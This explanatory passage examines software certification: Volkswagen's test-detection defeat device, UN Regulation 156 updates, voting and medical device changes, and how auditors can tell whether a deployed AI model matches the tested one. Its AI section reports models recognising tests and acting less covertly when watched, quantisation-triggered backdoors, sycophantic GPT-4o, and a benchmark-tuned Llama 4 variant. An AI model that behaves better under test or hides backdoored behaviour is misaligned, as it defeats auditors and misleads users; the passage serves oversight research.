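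Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how the software recognised a test. They studied program files and technical documents for an engine computer made by Bosch, the German parts supplier. The documents call the result of the detection the "acoustic condition", a name that gives no hint of emissions. The program works as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the program checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges are so wide that nearly every journey qualifies, and the program then assumes that a test is under way.
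2. It measures the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance that the car has covered.
3. For each test it knows, the program holds two curves, which give the shortest and longest distance that a car following the test could have covered by any given moment. If the actual distance falls outside those limits even once, the program rules out that test for the rest of the journey.
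4. When it has ruled out every test, it switches to normal driving mode. Certain other signs, such as a high count of engine revolutions, can also trigger the switch.
5. Other parts of the program use the current mode to choose their settings, including how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust gas to recirculate.

Let *d*(*t*) be the distance covered after *t* seconds, and let *L<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) and *U<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the lower and upper limits for test *i*. The car stays in test mode only while, for at least one test *i*, *L<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *U<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) has held at every moment so far.

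Suppose the program checks for just one test, and the limits after ten minutes are five and seven kilometres. A car on a motorway has covered 15 kilometres by then and a car in a traffic jam has covered two, so both have left test mode. A car on the rollers has covered six, so it stays in test mode and its exhaust stays clean. A car on an ordinary road that happens to have covered six kilometres also stays in test mode for a while. This mistake does Volkswagen almost no harm, but mistaking a test for ordinary driving could expose the whole scheme. The program therefore starts in test mode and leaves it only when the distance falls outside the limits.

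The detection became more elaborate over the years. In the documents that Contag and colleagues examined, the curves first appear in May 2007, with five pairs. There were seven pairs by 2009 and as many as ten in later files. Some of the later pairs were so loose that ordinary driving could easily fit them. One pair matched ten different official tests. Passat files from December 2014 add a steering check for these loose pairs. If the driver turns the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the program rules out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

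### Searching program files for the code

To find out how widespread the code was, Contag and colleagues wrote a tool called CurveDiff. They collected 963 program files for Volkswagen group cars, some from the company's website for repair shops and others from car-tuning enthusiasts. They had no source code, so the tool analyzed the compiled programs.

CurveDiff looks for places where a program reads values from two curves at the same point in time and compares both with a third value. It then extracts the curves and checks whether the distance travelled in an official test would stay between them. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for a pair of curves that closely follows a regulator's test, though an engine program may use curves for many other purposes that are innocent.

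The tool successfully analysed 924 files, typically in less than two minutes each. It found the detection code in 406, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the other 73, the manufacturer had set every pair to values that no journey could match, which switched this part of the detection off. (The paper's introduction gives the sample as 926 files, apparently a slip.) Contag and colleagues also confirmed that the detection result influenced the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 files. These figures count files, so they don't measure what share of cars on the road cheated.

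The 73 inactive cases matter for certification because the same instructions can be harmless in one car and illegal in another. Contag and colleagues report that Bosch wrote the program and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting numerical constants. They found strong evidence that Bosch had created the detection code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. A reference hash and the review therefore both have to cover the constants as well as the instructions.

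CurveDiff works well because its developers already knew what to look for. It would have missed a different method in the Fiat 500X, which they found by manually reading the documents and the program. That car cleans out its nitrogen-oxide trap less often once the engine has been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. The program waits until a test would probably be over, so it does not need to recognise one. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, which may have been literally true if the timer was the only mechanism.

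General Motors used a simpler method in Cadillacs sold between 1991 and 1995. The engine used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which stopped it from stalling but raised emissions above the limit. Inspectors always tested cars with the air conditioning off. A reviewer looking for suspicious curves or timers would have found only a setting with a plausible engineering purpose.

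### Measuring emissions on the road

A conformity test exposed Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable instruments. The engineers published the results in 2014. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the routes and instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

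The engineers could detect the excess emissions by driving in a way that no official test prescribed, and they did not need to see the program or suspect that it was cheating. Their measurements could not show what caused the excess, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. Regulators kept investigating, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September.

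A road test can reveal a method of cheating that nobody has thought of, but hills, cold weather and hard acceleration also raise emissions, so a small excess is weak evidence of cheating. Code analysis can provide much stronger evidence if it finds code that compares a journey with an official test. Neither method needs a reference hash, but once investigators have found the code, they can use a hash of the program to identify every other car that runs it.

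### AI models that recognise tests

People who test AI models have a similar problem, except that nobody has to program the cheating. A model can learn during training to distinguish tests from ordinary use and to behave better when it appears to be under test, which leaves investigators no programmed curves or timers to search for.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested OpenAI models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had deployed exactly the model that passed the tests, and still underestimate how often it acts covertly when nothing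 suggests a test. To measure that, the auditor would need records of ordinary use or tests that the model cannot distinguish from it.

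## Software updates after approval

The inspection methods for gaming machines and voting equipment work best when the certified version rarely changes. But a carmaker may send new software to a million cars over a mobile connection in one night. If an approval covered only the exact program first examined, every update would leave those cars running unapproved software, even if the update fixed a brake fault. Regulators therefore have to let manufacturers change approved software, and inspectors must still be able to distinguish authorised new programs from all others.

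Many countries in Europe and elsewhere, including Japan, apply vehicle rules that governments agree at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these, UN Regulation 156, has been in force since January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021, in the EU's official journal). The EU has been phasing it in since July 2022, with the last deadline in 2029, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. Great Britain set 1 June 2026 as its first compulsory date, for new types of vehicle (Vehicle Certification Agency, *New GB Type Approval Legislation*, 2025).

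### An update under UN Regulation 156

Under the regulation, the authority approves the manufacturer's process for handling updates, then relies on the manufacturer to submit the important ones for approval.

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority audits it and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The Vehicle Certification Agency examines the system and interviews the people involved. An authority can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate.
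2. The authority or its laboratory tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what it documented. If a wireless update fails, for example, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it will affect any approved system. It has to consider whether the update adds or alters functions, whether the approval documents need changing, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle.
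4. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer asks the authority to extend that approval to the new software. The authority may accept the existing evidence or require more tests.
5. The manufacturer records the new software and sends it to the vehicles.
6. Inspectors can later read an identification number from the vehicle and look up whether the authority has authorised that software.

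The manufacturer's own assessment in step 3 determines whether anyone outside the company examines the update. The authority has audited the assessment procedure, and the manufacturer must record each update, including whether it sought approval. But the regulation does not require the authority to confirm each decision before the cars receive the software. A manufacturer that finds no effect on the approval avoids waiting for an extension, so it has a reason to favor that finding in doubtful cases.

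### When the identification number changes

The number in step 6 is the RXSWIN, short for "Regulation X Software Identification Number". The X stands for the regulation. Steering falls under UN Regulation 79, so its number is the R79SWIN. A car can have several of these numbers, and an update to the brakes does not necessarily change the one for steering.

*UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) illustrates the scheme with a steering update. Zastrow worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association. In the example, a car has R79SWIN 0023 and a steering approval at extension 00. The manufacturer develops software that affects compliance with the steering rules, and the authority grants extension 01. The new software gets R79SWIN 0024, and the manufacturer notifies the authorities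 that cars already on the road may receive it.

Suppose the steering software also keeps the car in its lane, and the manufacturer has declared a limit on how hard the car may corner while doing so. This table follows the program through two updates and one act of tampering, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Program in the steering computer | Hash | R79SWIN | Steering approval |
|---|---|---|---|
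| Original | 7be1 | 0023 | Extension 00 |
| Update that rewords a fault message for mechanics | c05d | 0023 | Extension 00 |
| Update that raises the cornering limit | 19fa | 0024 | Extension 01 |
| A tuner's altered copy of that last update | e482 | 0024 | None |

The reworded message changes the hash but nothing that the approval covers, so the number stays at 0023. Raising the cornering limit means that the old tests no longer cover the car, so the manufacturer needs an extension and the number changes. The tuner has raised the limit further without changing the number.

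Unlike a hash, the RXSWIN is a number the manufacturer chooses, and it may cover many files. It resembles an engine program's Cal ID more than its CVN. UNECE requires the manufacturer to keep a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, with data such as checksums or hashes for checking them. An authority that had the register and a trustworthy copy of the program from the tuner's car would see that e482 was not in the register.

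A routine inspection is a much weaker check because the inspector reads the number through the diagnostic socket and relies on the car's software to report it correctly. Manufacturers must protect the number against unauthorised changes and explain the protection to the authority in confidence, but the tuner in the example doesn't need to change the number. If the software reports its number correctly, the inspection will reveal a car that missed an update or received software that nobody authorised for it. Even a full hash check would still depend on the manufacturer, which keeps the register.

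The number can also stay the same when the approval documents change. The European Union's law on vehicle approval calls an amendment an "extension" if, among other things, it needs new tests or changes the certificate itself. Other amendments are "revisions". Since UN Regulation 156 requires a new number only for an extension or a new approval, an update that leads only to a revision could keep the old number.

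### The 01 series and the disputes over it

The original regulation let manufacturers leave the RXSWIN out of a vehicle if they declared the vehicle's software versions to the authority. In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, adopted a stricter version, the 01 series of amendments. The vote was 42 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's documents. The new version makes the RXSWIN mandatory for software updates after a vehicle's registration, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date it became binding.

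Governments and carmakers have since disagreed about how to carry it out. Each RXSWIN belongs to a regulation other than Regulation 156, such as one on brakes or noise, and France wants to add provisions on software identification to all the regulations concerned. In February 2026 OICA doubted that this would add anything and warned of circular references between those regulations and Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September it objected that more than 100 regulations would need amending. France answered that the forum had instructed all its working groups to do the work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). A similar proposal for thirteen regulations, including those on brakes and steering, was also still under discussion that month.

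The delay matters because the number depends on those other regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* reports that Japan has asked whether a manufacturer may release an update that affects an approval if the regulation behind that approval does not yet refer to the numbering rules. Prohibiting such updates would prevent manufacturers from lawfully fixing some approved systems in cars on the road, while allowing them may leave inspectors with no number to read for those systems.

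Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval may see the manufacturer's register. Many cars are used in a country other than the one whose authority approved them. An inspector abroad can read "0024" from a car but cannot find out which files the number stands for without the register.

Governments and industry also disagree about who should audit the manufacturer. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. In May 2026 Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to do both. Carmakers and suppliers replied that a management system covers a whole company, and that companies typically use several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell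 Vehicle Retrofits*. They would rather have the authorities exchange information.

Germany's argument is currently the stronger one. The management system determines which updates an authority sees, so an authority that has not audited the system must trust someone else's audit. Full exchange of audit reports would remove much of the problem, but in September 2025 several governments already opposed automatic recognition of each other's certificates.

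Type approval was designed for vehicles in production, but a car may need software fixes long after the manufacturer stops building that model. The French proposals would not consider production definitively ended while the manufacturer intends to seek further extensions for software updates. Manufacturers could also obtain a separate approval for the software of older cars when new ones have different hardware or must meet newer rules.

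### The United States and the Tesla Boombox

The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety, although manufacturers need a government emissions certificate before they sell a car. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles, investigate and order recalls. A manufacturer can therefore release a safety-related update without prior approval. If it determines that its cars have a safety defect or don't meet a standard, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if an update can fix the problem overnight.

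In December 2020 Tesla sent its customers an update with a feature called Boombox, which let them play music and other sounds through the car's external loudspeaker. The same loudspeaker makes the noise that warns pedestrians of a slow-moving electric car, which is otherwise almost silent. A federal standard requires that warning, and Boombox could drown it out.

NHTSA began asking Tesla about Boombox in January 2021. In February 2022, Tesla recalled 578,607 cars. According to its recall report, the remedy was another wireless update, which disabled Boombox while the car was in a driving gear or neutral. Boombox could still play when a car moved without a driver in "Summon" mode, so Tesla announced a second recall that April, of about 595,000 cars.

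The cars had a compliant warning system when Tesla sold them, but an update undermined it for more than a year. A hash check would not have helped, because every car was running exactly the software Tesla intended. The American system corrected the fault only after the public had been exposed to it, and reaching a decision took far longer than delivering the fix.

UN Regulation 156 would have required the manufacturer to record Boombox as a new function and assess whether it affected the approval of the warning sound. That assessment might have exposed the conflict. But a manufacturer that thought of Boombox as entertainment could have concluded in good faith that it affected no approval, and the authority would then have had no reason to examine the update before its release.

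Updates can also hide a defect that already exists. In October 2021 NHTSA wrote to ask Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent out an update that helped its driver-assistance system detect emergency vehicles' lights. NHTSA was then investigating crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. If the update fixed a safety defect, the law required a recall, which puts the defect on the public record and lets NHTSA track how many cars have received the fix.

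### Filing and approval in China

China regulates car software updates before their release. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice on connected cars that requires manufacturers to file wireless updates with the ministry in advance. If an update changes technical parameters that the ministry has approved, the manufacturer must first get the change approved. Updates that add automated driving functions also need the ministry's permission. The notice forbids manufacturers from using updates to conceal defects, and updates that fix a defect must go through the recall system.

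The ministry went further in April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a car with driver assistance, when it told carmakers at a meeting to update software less often and not to test unfinished features on their customers. A compulsory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026 and covers many of the same topics as UN Regulation 156.

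Filing has an advantage over the UN scheme because the ministry receives a dated record of the updates the manufacturer considers minor as well as those it considers important, and can challenge a doubtful classification before the update reaches the road. If Tesla had been required to file Boombox in advance, an official who read "plays sounds through the external loudspeaker" might have thought of the pedestrian warning. Still, a ministry that receives thousands of filings will probably read few of them closely, and how much it can learn from each one depends on what the manufacturer includes.

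### Engineering change orders for voting equipment

American voting equipment changes far less often than car software, so the EAC can review every change. A manufacturer that wants to modify a certified system normally has to submit the new version for testing and certification. For small changes, it can use an engineering change order instead.

A change is minor if it leaves the system's reliability, functionality, capability and operation materially unaltered. A change to how the system counts votes cannot qualify. The manufacturer describes the proposed change and explains why it is minor. An accredited laboratory examines the explanation, runs any tests it thinks necessary and, if it agrees, endorses the change. The EAC then accepts or rejects it. The procedure originally covered hardware changes, such as replacing a printer part that is no longer available, and the EAC extended it to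 software in 2019.

A voting system manufacturer, unlike a carmaker under UN Regulation 156, does not make the final decision on whether a change is minor. But the EAC can approve a change after it has been made, as it did with the leftover image file on ES&S's ExpressVote devices, and a manufacturer that expects this has less reason to seek approval first.

Counties also need new reference hashes whenever the software changes. If they use the old hashes, a county that installed an approved change will get a mismatch, and a county that never installed it will still get a match.

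### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for products whose makers expect to change them repeatedly. Ordinarily, the maker of a medical device needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

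1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to judge them.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, including the data the maker will use and the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the program on images from new makes of scanner. Under the protocol, a retrained version must find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of 2,000 test scans and raise no more false alarms than the version it replaces. Only a version that meets both requirements may go to hospitals without another FDA review. The plan does not mention children, so the company must apply to the FDA again before offering the program for them, however well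 it performs.

The FDA approves a procedure and a limit on its results, while the EAC approves a particular change. The FDA's approach suits software that learns from data, because nobody can predict exactly what the retrained program will contain. For the same reason, the plan can't include reference hashes for retrained versions. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar hash in a hospital would need the company's record of which version passed which test, and would have to trust that the company ran the test honestly.

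The fixed test set also becomes less informative with use. If the company trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. If its developers can see the test scans, they may also fit the program to those scans, even unintentionally. An independent laboratory could prevent both problems by holding the scans and allowing only a few attempts, but updates would lose some of the speed that the plan was meant to provide.

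### The cost of waiting

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tells applicants in *Change type approval or data* that processing a change takes from a few weeks to several months, depending on the type of change. It charges €347 for an ordinary extension or adjustment of a certificate and €2,233 for a cybersecurity one. These fees are trivial for a carmaker, so the wait is the main burden.

Reviewing an update before release is better if the review prevents more harm than the delay causes. Let *r* be the harm that the unfixed fault does per day and *T* the number of days the review takes. Let *q* be the chance that the update contains a serious new fault, *c* the chance that the reviewers would find that fault, and *H* the harm the fault would do before the manufacturer could withdraw the update. The review prevents more harm than the delay causes if *qcH* > *rT*.

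Suppose a steering fault causes one crash every ten days. Delaying the fix for a 60-day review would lead to six crashes. If the update has a 2% chance of containing a new fault that would cause 50 crashes, and reviewers would find it half the time, the review prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.5 crashes on average, so the manufacturer should release the fix at once. For a feature like Boombox, *r* is practically zero, and even a slow review is worthwhile.

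Security fixes are harder to judge because the harm per day can rise suddenly. A vulnerability that nobody knows about does no damage, but once attackers learn of it, they may be able to exploit every unpatched device. Releasing the fix can reveal the vulnerability, since attackers can compare the old and new programs to see what changed. This makes it dangerous for countries to approve a fix at different times, since its release in the first country may expose devices in the others.

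Strict certification can discourage security updates. A county that installs a Windows security patch on its election computers without waiting for approval no longer has the certified configuration. If it waits, its computers pass the hash check but remain vulnerable to a known attack.

Unreviewed security updates can also do great damage. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The update had gone to all customers at once. Sending it to one computer in a hundred first would probably have limited the damage to a small fraction of this and delayed the update by only hours. In the formula, a gradual release reduces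 *H* without adding much to *T*, so it is a better safeguard than a long review when the fix is urgent.

To speed up security fixes, the FDA does not usually require advance review of changes that only strengthen a medical device's cybersecurity. The EU goes further and makes some security updates mandatory for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The European Commission's *Mandatory security software updates* lists approved models with vulnerable software, the version that must replace it, the type approval that applies afterwards and the deadline. A tachograph still running its originally approved software can therefore be non-compliant, so an inspector needs the current list as well as the original certificate.

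If the manufacturer alone decides what counts as a security fix, it could abuse an exemption for such fixes by adding new features to the same update. A regulator could allow urgent releases but require the manufacturer to submit the new program's hash, its source code and a list of changes on release. Inspectors would accept the hash provisionally, perhaps for 90 days, while a laboratory compared the old and new source code. If the laboratory found an undeclared feature, or the manufacturer failed to obtain approval in time, the regulator would remove the hash from the list and order the manufacturer to replace the program.

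## What counts as the same AI model

An inspector of voting machines knows what to hash, because the certified version is a fixed set of files. For an AI service, it isn't obvious which parts to include. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's software usually adds its own instructions, and a filter may inspect the question. A model then computes an answer from its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and another filter may check that answer. The company can change any of these parts overnight, or send some questions to a different model.

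The serving configuration is everything in this chain besides the weights. It includes the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), the filters, the numerical precision of the calculations, and the settings for how randomly the model picks its words. It also includes tools such as web search, and limits on how long the model may work on a task.

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that answers health questions. In 98% of 1,000 test conversations, it tells people with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance. The company then releases the chatbot, and a regulator wants to know whether the public is getting the model the auditor tested. The answer depends on what "the same model" means.

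### Three standards

1. Under the standard of identical weights, the deployed model is the same if the hash of its weights matches the reference hash. This is the closest equivalent to a field check on a voting machine.
2. Under the standard of identical weights and serving configuration, everything else that shapes the answers must match too. The company can list the configuration in a file, with a hash for each part, and then hash the list.
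3. Under the standard of equivalent behaviour, the files may differ as long as the deployed model answers as the audited one did, within a stated tolerance.

The third standard needs a measure of difference. A model picks its words partly at random, so it has a probability of giving each possible answer *y* to a question *x*. Call that probability *P*(*y*|*x*) for the audited model and *Q*(*y*|*x*) for the deployed one. A common measure of the difference between them is

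*d*(*x*) = ½ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> |*P*(*y*|*x*) − *Q*(*y*|*x*)|

The distance *d*(*x*) is the largest gap between the two models' chances of giving any particular kind of answer to a question *x*. The models count as equivalent if *d*(*x*) is no greater than a tolerance ε for every question in an agreed set. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the audited model recommends an ambulance 98% of the time for a question in the set, the deployed model must do so at least 97% of the time.

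Somebody has to choose the questions and the tolerance, and a model can match on every question in the set while differing on others. Small differences can also add up. If the company compares each update only with the one before, ten updates that each lose one percentage point could lower the 98% to 88% without any of them failing. The company therefore has to compare each update with the audited version and keep that version in working order.

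A deployment that meets the second standard also meets the first, and it should meet the third apart from small numerical differences between computers. Matching weights alone don't guarantee matching behaviour. Equivalent behaviour doesn't guarantee conformity either, since a deployed model that behaves exactly like the audited one will break the rules as often as the audited one does.

### A new system prompt

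In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which documents the company's tests, reports that some responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before and that child safety had room for improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of its own chatbot, claude.ai. A later card, for Mythos 5.1, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt again improved the handling of harmful requests on claude.ai.

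A hash of the weights would have been the same before and after that change. It would also be the same if another company built an app on the model with its own system prompt, and that app's users would not get Anthropic's instructions. A check of the weights therefore cannot show how the model responds to a suicidal user.

The second standard catches the change, but it can be too strict. Many system prompts contain the date, so a chatbot would count as a different model each day. An auditor could exempt the date and a few other harmless fields, much as OIML exempts the parts of a scale's software that are not legally relevant. Deciding what to exempt is harder for a system prompt than for a scale, because one added sentence of ordinary English can change answers on any subject.

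### Quantisation

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Suppose the new format allows only 16 values, from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and one of the model's calculations adds three weights:

```
Original:   0.31 - 0.52 + 0.69 = 0.48
Quantised:  0.30 - 0.50 + 0.70 = 0.50
```

The sum has hardly changed, but all three stored numbers have, so the file's hash is different. Four bits can represent sixteen different values, so a file that used 16 bits for each weight shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The first two standards treat the smaller file as a substitution, but the third usually accepts it.

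Evidence is mixed on whether a quantised model is usually as safe as the original. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantisation largely preserved trustworthiness, but warns that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantising generally makes a model less safe, although it sometimes makes the model refuse more often. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods than smaller ones, and that most of the studies tested only English. A company therefore can't assume that the original model's safety results apply to its quantised copy, even if nobody has tampered with it.

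Tampering can make a quantised model behave very differently from the full-precision original. Egashira and colleagues built models that looked harmless at full precision but became harmful when quantised (*Exploiting LLM Quantization*, 2024). One of these wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after a common 8-bit conversion. Other researchers have since built models whose hidden behaviour appears after further training rather than quantisation, according to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*.

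An auditor who tested only the full-precision version of such a model would approve it. The company could then truthfully show that it had started from the approved file.

Quantisation resembles compilation, so a laboratory could treat it like a trusted build, converting the approved weights itself with fixed tools and settings and recording the hash of the result. Hardware attestation could produce similar evidence without giving the laboratory the weights. Either method would show that the quantised file came from the approved weights. Egashira's quantised file did, so it would pass both checks. The auditor therefore has to test the quantised model itself.

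### Filters and routing between models

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, for requests about subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the app notifies the user.

The filters make a large difference to what the public can do. In a test of writing programs that exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded fully in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not report a Fable 5 score for this test, but concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the filters consistently caught such tasks in its evaluations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 therefore differ about tenfold in a dangerous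 ability despite having the same weights hash, as long as nobody finds a way around the filters.

Random testing could easily miss the difference. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus. An auditor who examined 20 ordinary sessions would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no switch, and might conclude that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 behave alike. The test questions have to include the filtered subjects.

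The name "Fable 5" covers several configurations. In the apps, the most recent Opus model answers some requests in place of Fable 5, so the release of a new Opus changes some of the answers users get. A configuration list containing only "latest Opus" would have the same hash before and after that release. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal to those requests by default, although they can choose to have Opus answer instead. Two days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how its filter for requests about building advanced AI worked.

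The configuration can also depend on who is using the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it applies stricter limits to people it believes are under 18. An auditor with an ordinary adult account does not encounter either restriction.

Testers often switch filters off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results do not reflect performance in public use.

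Testing the model with its filters off was a sensible way to measure the danger, because a thief who stole the weights would not run OpenAI's filters, and an ingenious user might get past them. If the model fails at a task in this test, the public version should fail too, since adding filters should not help it succeed. Success in the test does not show whether the public version would succeed, because the filters might block it.

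The inference also fails if the public version has better tools or more time. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six long hacking tasks with a limit on how much text it could process, and the model solved five of them every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An auditor who had kept the limit could have reported that the model could not solve the sixth task.

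Developers' own tests also mix configurations. OpenAI tested its model on harmful requests without the safeguards used in public, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that group turned on. Both sets of results appear in the same system card, so readers have to check the conditions for each table.

### When the tested model was not the released one

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and submitted one to LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between their answers. The submission, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, came second. Many users assumed it was the version Meta had released, but the released version answered in a noticeably different style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

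LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena ranked the unmodified version below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark results.

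The word "Experimental" was in the name, so Meta had not hidden the difference completely. But people who downloaded Llama 4 could learn little from the ranking about the model they had. A hash of the public weights would not have helped them unless LMArena had also published the hash of the model it ranked. Users noticed the mismatch from the style of the answers, in effect applying a crude version of the third standard.

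Later that month, on 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version of the model. ChatGPT's users therefore encountered at least three variants within a few days, all called GPT-4o. Under the first standard, the adjusted prompt did not create a new model, even though OpenAI wrote it to change the model's behaviour.

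OpenAI was more open about a later update. When it updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, it kept their names but published a separate card with new safety tests, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The card appeared only 15 days after OpenAI had first added information about the two models to the GPT-6 Astra card. Because the names stayed the same, anyone who cites a test of "GPT-6 Sol" now has to give the date to show which version was tested.

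Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and their results can mislead people about other versions of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

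The results on the first simulation are weak evidence by themselves. If the two checkpoints had been equally good and nine of the 20 attempts had succeeded, a gap at least this large would have occurred by chance about 37% of the time. Success on the second simulation, which no model had completed before, is more convincing. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about 15 hacking tests and also found the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, much stronger than the early one. Epoch AI explains that sceptics who had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were partly right, because some of the published scores belonged to the early version.

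With Mythos 5, too, some tests used earlier versions instead of the final model. AISI tested its hacking abilities on early checkpoints. Anthropic used an earlier version for several tests of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, including the work with outside experts. It had trained that version without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly compare this version with the final one, but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

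That expectation is plausible, since the two versions came from the same training effort. But Anthropic also considered whether the model could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons to be a much closer call than before, and a small difference between versions matters more when the result is close to a threshold. Anthropic ran its automated tests for that threshold on the final Mythos 5, which reduces the problem.

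Testing checkpoints is practical because outside experts may need weeks, and the developer usually wants to continue training in the meantime. A simple safeguard would be to repeat a few of the most informative tests on the final version and publish both sets of scores.

Mismatches also happen by mistake. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after publishing them because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. All the 2026 cases are known because the developers or testers disclosed them, so they can't be used to estimate how many mismatches go unreported.

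### Where the law draws the line

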